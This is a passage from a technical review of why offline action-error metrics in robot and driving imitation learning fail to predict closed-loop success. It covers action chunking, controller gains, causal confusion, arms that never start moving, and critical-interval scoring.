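Some policies that aren't simple avoid the exponential growth. Suppose every step multiplies a deviation *x* by the same factor, either 2 or −2, and the policy has no information about which. If it alternates between adding 2*x* and subtracting 2*x*, it cancels the deviation within two steps. Choosing between them at random also works in most runs, since each step has a 50% chance of removing the deviation, but in an unlucky run the deviation grows quickly. Developers often use diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing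 noise, because experts may solve a task in several ways. In the simulations, such a policy did better than ordinary imitation even though the expert had only one way of acting.

A richer policy may not be enough for systems that are unstable without the expert, such as a robot balancing on two legs. Simchowitz and colleagues give another family of problems in which the loss can grow as 2^*H*, up to a ceiling, whatever policy the algorithm returns, so the remedy has to come from the data. If the expert's states are spread out in every direction, so that the recordings include corrections, the loss from ordinary imitation of a smooth, stabilising expert has a bound that grows only in proportion to *H*.

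### Action chunking

Many robot policies predict a chunk of several actions and carry it out before observing the state again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that this can keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. The policy can't react wrongly to a deviation within a chunk, so the system has time to reduce it.

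Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step on its own, but the policy's reaction adds 20% of the deviation each time it observes the state. A policy that observes the state at every step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 each time, or 45-fold over 40 steps. If it observes the state only every fourth step and doesn't react in between, each four-step chunk multiplies the deviation by 1.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.80, and 11% is left after 40 steps.

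The theorem of Zhang and colleagues bounds the squared distance between the imitator's run and the expert's by the squared action error on the expert's data times a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the task. Action chunks must exceed a minimum length, which grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The theorem also assumes that the policy would stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate. In their experiments, they simply trained networks to predict several actions at once.

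One experiment used a system of the type in the lower bound, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. In closed loop, policies with shorter chunks could drift exponentially even though they observed the system more often, while longer chunks limited the drift. Because all the policies matched the training data almost perfectly, that agreement couldn't have identified the better ones.

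Zhang and colleagues also tested chunking on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. Very long chunks lowered the success rate, since executing 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the robot without feedback for 1.6 seconds. In this task, the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, so the robot and controller together form a stable system for the policy to command. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking made performance much worse there.

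### Noise during demonstrations

When collecting demonstrations for systems that may be unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. In the two-system example, the noise would push *x* away from 0, and the recordings would show whether the expert responds with −1.5*x* or +0.875*x*.

If the dynamics and the policies are smooth and the expert stabilises the system, the squared distance between the learned policy's run and the expert's is at most proportional to the number of steps times the squared action error, measured on a dataset that is half noisy and half clean. This dataset can be collected in one round, whereas DAgger needs several.

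The dataset needs both its clean half and its noisy half. In one example, the expert moves straight to a target and stays there, but with noise the recorded states lie in a ring around the target and almost never at its centre. A policy could match the expert on every noisy recording and still act wrongly at the target, an error that one clean demonstration would reveal.

On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, policies trained this way did about as well as, or better than, those trained with DAgger. On HalfCheetah, strong noise improved the policy when the dataset recorded the expert's intended actions, but was disastrous when it recorded the noisy ones.

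Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, use existing data to train the policy to match both the expert's action and how that action changes from one step to the next. They bound the policy's distance from the expert's path by the largest action error on that path times a factor that can grow exponentially with time. Their method aims to reduce the action error but does not change the factor.

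With only 10,000 recorded steps per task, the addition raised one offline reinforcement learning method's average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks from 13.6 to 39.9. It also changed how the method estimated future rewards, so better imitation may not explain the whole gain. Noise-free recordings still show only how the expert's action changes along the expert's own path, and the lower bounds still apply to simple policies trained on them.

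### Controller gains

Many robot policies output target positions for the joints, and a controller turns each target into a force. This is usually a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which acts like a spring with a shock absorber. It has two settings, called gains. The stiffness *k* sets how strongly it pulls the joint towards the target, and the damping *d* sets how strongly it resists movement. A controller with low stiffness is compliant, and one with enough damping to prevent overshooting is overdamped.

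If the policy's target is wrong by ξ, the joint's deviation *e* from the expert's path follows

$$m\ddot e+d\,\dot e+k\,e=k\,\xi$$

where *m* is the mass and the dots are rates of change over time. The error enters as a force multiplied by the stiffness, and the damping removes the energy it adds. If the errors are independent from moment to moment, with mean zero and variance *s*², these two effects eventually balance. Random forces add energy at a rate of *k*²*s*²/(2*m*), and damping removes it at a rate of *d* times the average squared speed, so the average squared speed is *k*²*s*²/(2*md*). On average, the spring also holds as much energy as the movement, so the squared deviation is *m*/*k* times the squared speed. The mass cancels, leaving

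$$\operatorname{Var}(e)=\frac{s^2k}{2d}$$

With *s*² = 1, a stiffness of 4 and a damping of 1, the variance is 2. With *s*² = 2, a stiffness of 1 and a damping of 2, it is 0.5. The second robot's policy has twice the squared prediction error, but the arm ends up with a quarter of the position variance. (For a controller that updates in short steps, both variances are multiplied by roughly the step length, which doesn't change their order.)

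Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, derived this formula to explain a series of experiments on controller gains. Collecting new demonstrations for each setting would have changed both the states and the actions, so they recorded the forces in one set of simulated demonstrations. For each setting, they then calculated the targets that would have produced the same forces:

$$\text{target}=\text{position}+\frac{\text{force}+d\times\text{velocity}}{k}$$

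The robot's movements were nearly identical in all the resulting datasets, and only the action labels differed. Bronars and colleagues trained policies for a grid of gains on six tasks and ran each policy 100 times. The table compares the average success rates of compliant, overdamped settings with those of the rest of the grid.

| Task | Compliant and overdamped | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 85.1% | 39.0% |
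| Dishwasher opening | 70.1% | 45.6% |
| Mug hanging | 62.4% | 40.9% |
| Two-handed handover | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| Dishrack loading | 28.2% | 14.8% |
| Dishrack unloading | 12.7% | 6.9% |

The more successful policies had higher validation losses, partly because the scale of the actions depends on the controller's stiffness. With a tenth of the stiffness, a stationary arm needs a target ten times as far away to exert the same force. The same percentage error in that distance is then ten times as large in absolute terms and a hundred times as large when squared, but it produces the same error in force. Validation losses at different gains therefore aren't directly comparable.

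To test the explanation without a learned policy, Bronars and colleagues replayed fixed action sequences with added random noise, which they scaled to the validation losses seen in training. Compliant, overdamped controllers still completed the task in most runs, while stiff ones failed completely. On a real Franka arm, with 100 new demonstrations for each of four controller settings, the compliant, overdamped setting again had the highest success rate. Such settings needn't make demonstrations harder to collect, since 12 people who steered the arm in 1,297 trials did about as well with them as with stiffer settings.

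Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own actions, produced successful policies at all the gains tested. A similar reversal appeared when policies moved from a simulator to the real arm. The simulator reproduced the arm's response to test signals most accurately when the controller was stiff and overdamped, but policies trained with those gains strayed furthest from their simulated paths on the real arm, mainly because it oscillated.

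### Loss times amplification

Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, extended the variance formula to a bound on the probability of failure. A run fails if the arm strays more than a distance *r* from the expert's path within *T* steps. For an arm with *n* joints, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le 2n(T+1)\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2n\,\Gamma\,(\ell+g)}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the validation loss and *g* is an allowance for the difference between this loss and the error during a run. The amplification Γ measures how strongly the controller turns past action errors into a position error, and it depends on the controller's gains. Because Γ multiplies the loss, a policy with twice the loss of another but a quarter of the amplification has a smaller bound on its failure rate, if *g* is negligible.

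Seo first simulated a single joint with four pairs of gains and identical random action errors. The failure rate was 1% for the compliant, overdamped pair, 75% for the stiff, underdamped pair, and 22% and 26% for the other two.

Seo also tested learned policies that moved a can with a simulated arm, training three policies for each setting on the same expert movements. Seo estimated the amplification by slightly perturbing each policy's action and measuring how far the arm deviated. Seo then squared the result and multiplied it by an action error measured near the policy's own runs.

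| Controller | Validation loss | Loss × amplification | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, overdamped | 0.679 | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 0% |
| Stiff, overdamped | 0.382 | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.3% |
| Compliant, underdamped | 0.714 | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 21.3% |
| Stiff, underdamped | 0.270 | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 89.3% |

Choosing by validation loss would select the setting that fails most often. The rank correlation between loss and failure is −0.4, whereas a useful loss would correlate positively with failure. The product ranks all four settings correctly, but a random ordering would do so one time in 24. Estimating the amplification requires running the policy, so the product isn't a purely offline score. Failure here means leaving the expert's path, and an arm that leaves it might still move the can. Bronars and colleagues measured completed tasks, so their experiments are stronger evidence in this respect.

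The analysis assumes that action errors are independent and average to zero. Seo considers this most realistic for fast controllers whose errors come mainly from noise that is new at each step, such as sensor noise. A learned policy can also have a persistent bias, such as always aiming 1 cm too far left. The spring then pulls the joint to the wrong target and holds it there. In the equation above, a constant ξ eventually gives *e* = ξ, whatever the stiffness and damping.

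If the errors in the earlier numerical example were constant, the squared deviations would be 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 0.5, and the policy with the lower prediction error would be better. Errors that persist for a while and then change fall in between. Seo's bound can allow for them with a larger error term, but low stiffness and high damping then help less.

The analysis also assumes that the arm's position doesn't affect the errors, which is why the amplification stays limited however long the task lasts. In the two-system example, however, the imitator's error grows with the deviation it has already caused. Gentler gains reduce the effect of each error on the arm's position, but they don't ensure that the policy reacts correctly once the arm leaves the expert's path.

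## Misleading cues and missing situations in recorded data

The errors described so far hurt performance mainly by taking a policy away from the states in the recordings. A policy can also fail in a familiar state if it relies on a cue that predicts the expert's action only while the expert is in control. Held-out recordings don't expose this problem, because the expert was in control there too.

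### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network with the dashboard in view learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

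The brake light is an effect of braking, and it predicts the next action only because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. This kind of failure, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause, is called causal confusion. A typical symptom is worse performance when the policy has more information.

To test for this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of policies for five simple tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower validation loss but also a lower score.

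In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, a driving network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

The 2019 remedy from de Haan and colleagues trains one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then searches for the right subset. Searching by running the policies and comparing their returns recovered much of the lost performance on all five tasks. Searching by asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets disagreed helped on two tasks but failed on the three Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this failure to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward.

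### Copying the previous action

The most common misleading cue is the expert's own previous action. Suppose the expert's action changes on a share *s* of the steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action then has a match rate of

$$1-s$$

A policy that always repeats the previous action differs from the recording only when the driver switches between braking and accelerating. If the driver switches once every 20 seconds and the recording has 10 steps per second, the policy's match rate is 99.5%. At 30 steps per second, it is 99.8%, although the policy is no better. In closed loop, the previous action is the policy's own, so a car that starts at a red light with its brake on never moves. A policy that reacts to the light but chooses the wrong pedal on 3% of steps would get through the junction, but its match rate is only 97%.

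Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, described the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. This can happen even when the previous action isn't an input, because the policy can often infer it from two successive observations. They trained policies for six simulated robots on pairs of successive joint positions, then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. On all six robots, the imitators' actions were more predictable than the expert's. Imitators that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. A walking robot fell because one knee kept repeating its last movement, and some running robots never started to run.

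Their remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. Training removes the information that makes this possible, except for what the policy also needs to predict the next action. On the hopping robot, the change made held-out error much worse and the reward better:

| Policy | Held-out squared error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
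| Ordinary imitation | 0.00089 | 293 |
| With the second network | 0.00948 | 683 |

The policy with about a tenth of the other policy's error earned less than half its reward. Neither came close to the expert's reward of 1,780. Further limiting the information available to the policy raised the reward to 1,086, but the method did not significantly improve policies that work from images.

### The stopped car that stays stopped

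Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure, which they called the inertia problem, in networks that received a camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is almost always stationary at the next. A network can therefore learn that a speed of zero means "don't accelerate", and a car that stops for any reason may never start again.

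One study measured how often a trained driving policy gets stuck by counting the simulated drives that failed after the car had stood still for at least 8 seconds without using the throttle. The share of such failures grew as the training data increased from 2 hours to 100. Most of the extra recordings showed ordinary driving, which strengthened the correlation between standing still and staying still. In most conditions, the best results came from only 10 hours of data.

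As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reduced the problem further by training the network to predict when the car should move, but a few failures remained. Other traffic can free a stuck car, because the changing scene can lead the network to a different action, but on an empty street the scene may stay the same indefinitely.

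### Driving models and the car's own motion

A similar shortcut cast doubt on a popular open-loop test of driving models. The test measures the error in the path a planner chooses for the next three seconds, using nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera images, using only 21 numbers describing the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base and 1.03 m for UniAD, two leading camera-based models. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy that couldn't drive in the real world.

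The recent positions came from a human driver, so they might give away the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed them, and the error was still only 0.35 m. They found that the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Even continuing straight at the current speed gave an average error of 0.83 m, lower than UniAD's without information about the car's own motion.

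The camera-based models relied on the same shortcut when it was available. Replacing all of VAD's images with blank ones raised its error from 0.37 m to 0.46 m, even though it could no longer detect anything around the car. Halving its speed input while keeping the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m.

Unlike the brake light, speed is a valid cue, because it helps determine where a car will be in three seconds. But the test contained too few situations in which the right path depended on anything else. In closed loop, a policy's speed also depends on its own earlier actions, so a policy that only continues its present motion will not stop for an obstacle.

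Li and colleagues found that the own-motion network's planned paths crossed the kerb 2.93% of the time, against 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested the own-motion network of Zhai and colleagues on scenes more varied than those in nuScenes, and it had both the highest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving of the models tested. Its success on nuScenes therefore depended partly on how simple that dataset is.

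### Later cases and remedies

A cue unrelated to the policy's own actions can also fail in deployment. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking for the bowl. It then grasps the cup in every training example but can miss it when someone moves the bowl. Held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen would have the same arrangement, so they would not reveal the error.

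Later remedies try to make the policy rely on the right parts of the image. OREO hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any of them. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked while doing the task, and combining it with OREO works better than OREO alone.

In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues reported a new case in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They keep a large robot policy fixed and train a small network to correct it. A person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the small network learns the difference between the person's action *h* and the large policy's action *b*. If the small network receives *b* as an input, it can learn to output *h* − *b*. Adding this to *b* cancels out the large policy's action and leaves only *h*, so the small network has to learn the whole task from a few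 corrections. They therefore leave *b* out of the inputs.

In a real socket-insertion task, their system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out *b*.

Guo and colleagues describe causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning, because nobody has shown that a remedy for one case works for another. They also note that the name is disputed, since at least one earlier paper attributes the failures to a change in the states the policy encounters once it takes over, rather than to confusion about causes. Under either explanation, the policy can score well on held-out recordings and then fail when it takes control.

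The most general remedy is still to ask the expert about states that the policy itself reaches, as DAgger does. If a car is stuck at a green light, the expert will say that it should accelerate, which reveals the disagreement. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, DAgger with 1,000 queries earned a reward of 2,170 on the walking robot, compared with 1,296 for their own method, which used only recordings.

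### Four robot policies from 12 to 200 demonstrations

Mandlekar and colleagues' 2021 robomimic study was an early warning about using validation loss to choose policies for robot arms. According to Cowling's summary, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best checkpoint. In an October 2026 study, Cowling examined the problem on a real arm with four newer kinds of policy and looked for its cause.

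The task was to pick up a green ball from among two red ones and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds. The policies and trials came from Cowling's companion study (2026), *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control. Cowling set 25 aside for validation and trained each kind of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the others, usually several times with different random seeds. (A seed fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.)

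Of the four policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> had already learned from large collections of robot data. Cowling also trained Diffusion Policy on a second version of the demonstrations, described below, making five model lines in total. The analysis covers 82 checkpoints and 930 trials with ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

The inverted ranking mentioned earlier comes from these five lines at 200 demonstrations, where held-out action error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90. Diffusion Policy on the original demonstrations had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials across all dataset sizes.

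The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a random ordering of five lines would reach +0.90 or higher one time in 24. The number of steps scored also differed, and that difference alone could have produced much of the ranking. ACT, scored over 100 steps, had the highest error, and Diffusion Policy, scored over 24, had the lowest.

SmolVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub> allow a fairer comparison, since Cowling scored both over 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost the same (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π<sub>0.5</sub> in 73%. The problem for this pair is mainly that the errors don't reflect the large difference in success, rather than that they reverse the order.

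### Arms that never start

Most of that difference came from trials in which the arm never left its rest pose:

| Model line | Steps scored | Trials in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 50 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, idle frames removed | 24 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | 24 | 96% |

This failure cannot appear in the demonstrations, because the operator always moved eventually. If anything, the demonstrations encouraged it, because they began with a pause before the operator's first movement. The pause lasted a median of 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames, and holding still was correct on nearly all of these frames.

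A policy that predicts one action at a time could hold still whenever the arm is at rest and otherwise copy the operator perfectly. In an average demonstration of 514 frames, it would be wrong only on the frame where the movement starts, so it would match the operator on 99.8% of frames. But it would never pick up a ball, because the arm would never start moving. The quadratic bound allows this kind of loss, in which one disagreement per run makes the whole task fail.

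Cowling tested the explanation by removing the pauses, which made up 17.4% of all frames, and training Diffusion Policy again. Across four pairs of models matched by seed and number of demonstrations, successes rose from 2 in 40 trials (5%) to 34 in 70 (49%). The models trained without the pauses scored slightly worse on their own validation data. The two validation sets contain different frames, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the large improvement couldn't have been predicted from either. Because the experiment changed the training data directly, it is much stronger evidence than the correlation across model lines.

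The pauses don't seem to fully explain the freezing, however. Diffusion Policy executes 24 actions, or 0.8 seconds, before replanning. At a random moment in an 84-frame pause, the operator has a 24 in 84 chance of moving within the next 24 frames. A policy that started moving with this probability each time it planned would stay still for a 30-second trial about four times in a million. The frozen policies were therefore much less likely to start moving than the operator had been.

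Lighting was part of the reason. The main trials took place in a dimmer room than the demonstrations. When Cowling made the room brighter, the original Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 trials, up from 2 of 50 in dim light. SmolVLA changed less, from 32 to 36 of 50. Testing on held-out demonstrations recorded in the original lighting can't reveal this sensitivity either.

Other robot policies have had the same problem. Cowling cites a 2024 report that OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy, froze during tests until its developers filtered out training actions with almost no movement. The original Diffusion Policy paper argued that predicting whole sequences of actions reduces freezing, but in Cowling's study a policy that predicts sequences still froze in nearly every trial.

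Held-out error was a much better indicator of success once the arm moved. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the trials in which it started, close to the 73% for π<sub>0.5</sub>, as their similar errors would suggest. Across SmolVLA's 20 checkpoints, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.81 among started trials, but the correlation between error and how often the arm started was only −0.18.

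### Error as a measure of the amount of data

Within each model line, checkpoints with lower held-out error succeeded more often, but both error and success also depended on the number of demonstrations. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. To test whether the error helped predict success once the number of demonstrations was known, Cowling simulated results in which each checkpoint had the average success rate for its number of demonstrations.

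| Model line | Observed ρ | ρ expected from number of demonstrations | ρ among models with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle frames removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The observed correlations are about as strong as the simulated ones, so a developer could have predicted success about as well by counting demonstrations. None of the correlations in the last column differs clearly from zero.

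Held-out error closely follows the amount of data because more demonstrations cover the table more densely. The ball in a typical held-out recording was 19 mm from the nearest ball position in the training data with 12 demonstrations, and 5 mm away with 200.

The results in the last column may arise because the error misses real differences between seeds, or because there are few to find. The second explanation is plausible for ACT, because the success rates of its seeds differed by no more than chance would produce. Most checkpoints had only ten trials, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the results differed by 2 successes in 10 on average.

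SmolVLA's four seeds differed by more than chance in how often the arm started. At 200 demonstrations, it started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 trials, while the seeds' held-out errors differed by only about 1%.

Error on the training demonstrations is even less suitable for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. A model trained on only 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly but usually fails on the robot. For ACT, the rank correlation between loss on training demonstrations and success was +0.86, meaning that models with higher loss tended to succeed more often.

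### Why loss can rise while action error falls

ACT's validation loss is itself an action error, and the two scores moved together during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the two scores diverged. In all 15 combinations of model line and number of demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose. The action error stayed roughly level when there were few demonstrations and fell when there were many.

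The reason lies in how these policies train. In a simplified version of diffusion training, the computer takes a demonstrated action *a*, adds random noise ε multiplied by a noise level σ, and has the network estimate ε from the result. If the network's estimate amounts to restoring the action as *â* instead of *a*, its squared error is

$$\left(\frac{\hat a-a}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The loss averages this over many noise levels. At low noise levels, dividing by σ makes a small mistake in the action count heavily.

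Suppose the right joint angle in a held-out scene is 11°, and the angle in the most similar training scene is 10°. Early in training, full denoising might end at 13°, 2° off. At a noise level of 0.1°, the network barely changes the corrupted action, so *â* is about 0.1° from *a* and the squared error is about (0.1/0.1)² = 1. After long training, the network has memorised the 10° action and pulls every input towards it. The final action is now only 1° off, but the squared error at that noise level is (1/0.1)² = 100.

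Cowling gives this kind of explanation, drawing on earlier evidence that diffusion policies trained on small datasets behave much like lookup tables. The explanation is consistent with the loss on the training demonstrations, which kept falling until the end. The same argument applies to SmolVLA because it uses flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts the direction from a noisy action back to a clean one.

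Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of its planned length, when the held-out action error was up to 41% higher than at the end of the full run.

### Uses of held-out error

Cowling still considers held-out action error useful for deciding when to stop training. ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20 to 40% of its training steps. Only Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving on unseen demonstrations when training ended. Held-out error can also expose a broken training run or an incorrect list of demonstrations, because the affected model's error stands out from that of similar models.

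The evidence for stopping training when the error levels off is incomplete, because only final checkpoints were tested on the robot. Success might have continued to rise after the error levelled off. In a 2024 community experiment that Cowling cites, ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%.

All these results come from one task, one arm and one operator. Training also used the same number of steps for every dataset size, so each frame came up about a seventeenth as often with 200 demonstrations as with 12. Insufficient training could therefore explain some of the levelling-off in success with larger datasets.

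Cowling advises against using held-out error to choose between seeds, fully trained checkpoints or kinds of policy, or to decide which models to try on the robot. Here, a shortlist based on held-out error would have put the model line that almost never moved at the top, although shortlisting is the use that would save the most work. Measuring error only at critical moments, or checking offline whether a policy would start from rest, might make a shortlist safer. For trials on the robot, Cowling recommends reporting the overall success rate, how often the arm fails to start, and the success rate among trials in which it does start.

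## What a disagreement costs, and when it helps

A plain action error weights every recorded step equally. But when a robot picks something up, its arm spends most steps travelling through free space, where small errors rarely matter, and only a few steps grasping the object. By the performance difference identity, a disagreement changes the return by the advantage of the action the candidate takes. The size of that advantage ranges from zero to the value of the whole task, and when the advantage is positive, the disagreement helps.

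### One agreement rate, many returns

Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions per run, 90 while its gripper travels to a cup and 10 while it grasps the cup. A wrong decision on the way does no harm, because the next decision corrects it, but one wrong decision during the grasp knocks the cup over. Three policies each agree with the reference policy on 90% of decisions. The first makes all its mistakes on the way and always succeeds. The second makes mistakes at random, so it succeeds in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of runs. The third gets the whole grasp wrong and always fails.

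Averages of continuous errors can mislead in the same way:

| | Squared error in transit (90 steps) | Squared error in the grasp (10 steps) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Policy B | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |

If the errors are in centimetres, A is 1 cm off in transit and 2 cm off in the grasp, and B is the reverse. If the gripper has to be within 1.5 cm of the right position to close around the cup, B succeeds and A fails, although A's average error is about a third of B's.

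An advantage-weighted error corrects this by multiplying each squared error by a weight *w*(*s*), the number of points that one unit of squared error loses in state *s*:

$$L_w(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w(s_n)\,(\hat a_n-a_n)^2$$

With a weight of 1 in transit and *w* in the grasp, the weighted errors add up to 90 + 40*w* for A and 360 + 10*w* for B. B has the lower total if *w* is above 9, so B is the better policy if an error in the grasp does more than nine times as much harm as the same error in transit.

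When actions are discrete, the equivalent score is the average of −*A*(*s*, π(*s*)). Computed on recorded states, this score accounts for the size of each disagreement but still leaves out states that only the candidate reaches.

Advantages are hard to obtain, though. To find out how much reward one changed action loses, a developer has to let the reference policy finish the run after that action, and repeat this many times if outcomes are random. The alternative is to train a model to predict future rewards, but its predictions will have errors.

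### Critical Interval MSE

The method that Huang and colleagues proposed in June 2026 gives the decisive parts of a recording a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. An AI agent that can interpret images finds the decisive parts by watching the video of each held-out demonstration. It follows the same written instructions for every task, without labelled examples. The agent first scans the whole video, then examines frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart wherever a decisive part might begin or end.

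The agent is told to mark purposeful contact with an object (from about 5 cm before the touch), careful positioning near a target (from about 10 cm away) and anything visibly difficult or risky, such as handling a fragile object. It leaves out long movements through free space and idling after success. If the operator tried the same thing several times, it marks only the final attempt. The agent never sees the candidates' predictions, so its choice of intervals can't favour one of them.

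Huang and colleagues then make two adjustments to bring the predictions closer to what the robot would do. Many robot policies predict overlapping chunks of actions, and the robot executes an average of the recent predictions for each moment, so the first adjustment is to score this average instead of a single prediction. The second is to let a predicted action match the demonstrated action one step earlier or later, so that a slightly early grasp doesn't count as a mistake.

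The final score is the median squared error in the marked frames. The paper compares it with a plain error that is also a median, but taken over whole recordings. In the example above, that median is 1 for A and 4 for B whatever happens in the grasp, because ten steps out of 100 are too few to affect it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of baseline.

Across the 27 simulated policies mentioned earlier, the critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for the plain error. Choosing the policy with the lowest plain error would select one that succeeded in 10.8% of trials, while choosing by critical-interval error would select the best one, which succeeded in 53.3%. Huang and colleagues resampled the trials to see how much chance affected the correlations, and got 95% intervals of −0.90 to −0.80 for the critical-interval error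 and −0.67 to −0.52 for the plain error. These intervals don't account for the choice of policies, and 25 of the 27 are variants of a single model, X-VLA.

The plain error did worst on five policies that differed only in the amount of training data:

| Share of training data | Plain error (thousandths) | Critical-interval error (thousandths) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.583 | 3.046 | 10.8% |
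| 40% | 5.686 | 2.899 | 17.9% |
| 60% | 5.613 | 2.908 | 17.5% |
| 80% | 5.909 | 2.894 | 20.0% |
| 100% | 6.022 | 2.914 | 18.8% |

Here the plain error had a rank correlation of +0.90 with success, which is the wrong sign, since lower error should go with higher success. Choosing the candidate with the lowest plain error would give a selection regret of 9.17 percentage points. The critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.70 with success, and choosing by it would give no regret.

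The success rates of the last four policies are within 2.5 points of one another, too close to tell apart with 240 trials each. The more reliable finding is that the clearly worst policy had the lowest plain error and the highest critical-interval error. Huang and colleagues suggest that more data changed the policies' behaviour in parts of the task that don't affect success. This needn't happen elsewhere, since more demonstrations lowered held-out error in Cowling's study.

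Dividing each error by the size of the action left the correlation at +0.90, so the small size of decisive actions doesn't alone explain the improvement. Keeping the two adjustments but scoring whole recordings gave a correlation of only −0.69 across all 27 policies, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from scoring only the intervals. Their exact position matters less, since shifting them by up to 40% of their length had little effect.

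The plain error alone correctly ranked all five checkpoints saved at different stages of training. A developer who only wants to know whether more training helps may not need the intervals.

### New conditions and real robots

Huang and colleagues also tested the policies under conditions absent from training, with validation recordings that had the same changes:

| Change | ρ, plain | ρ, critical intervals | Regret, plain | Regret, critical intervals |
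|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in new positions | −0.77 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| New backgrounds and table textures | −0.68 | −0.66 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
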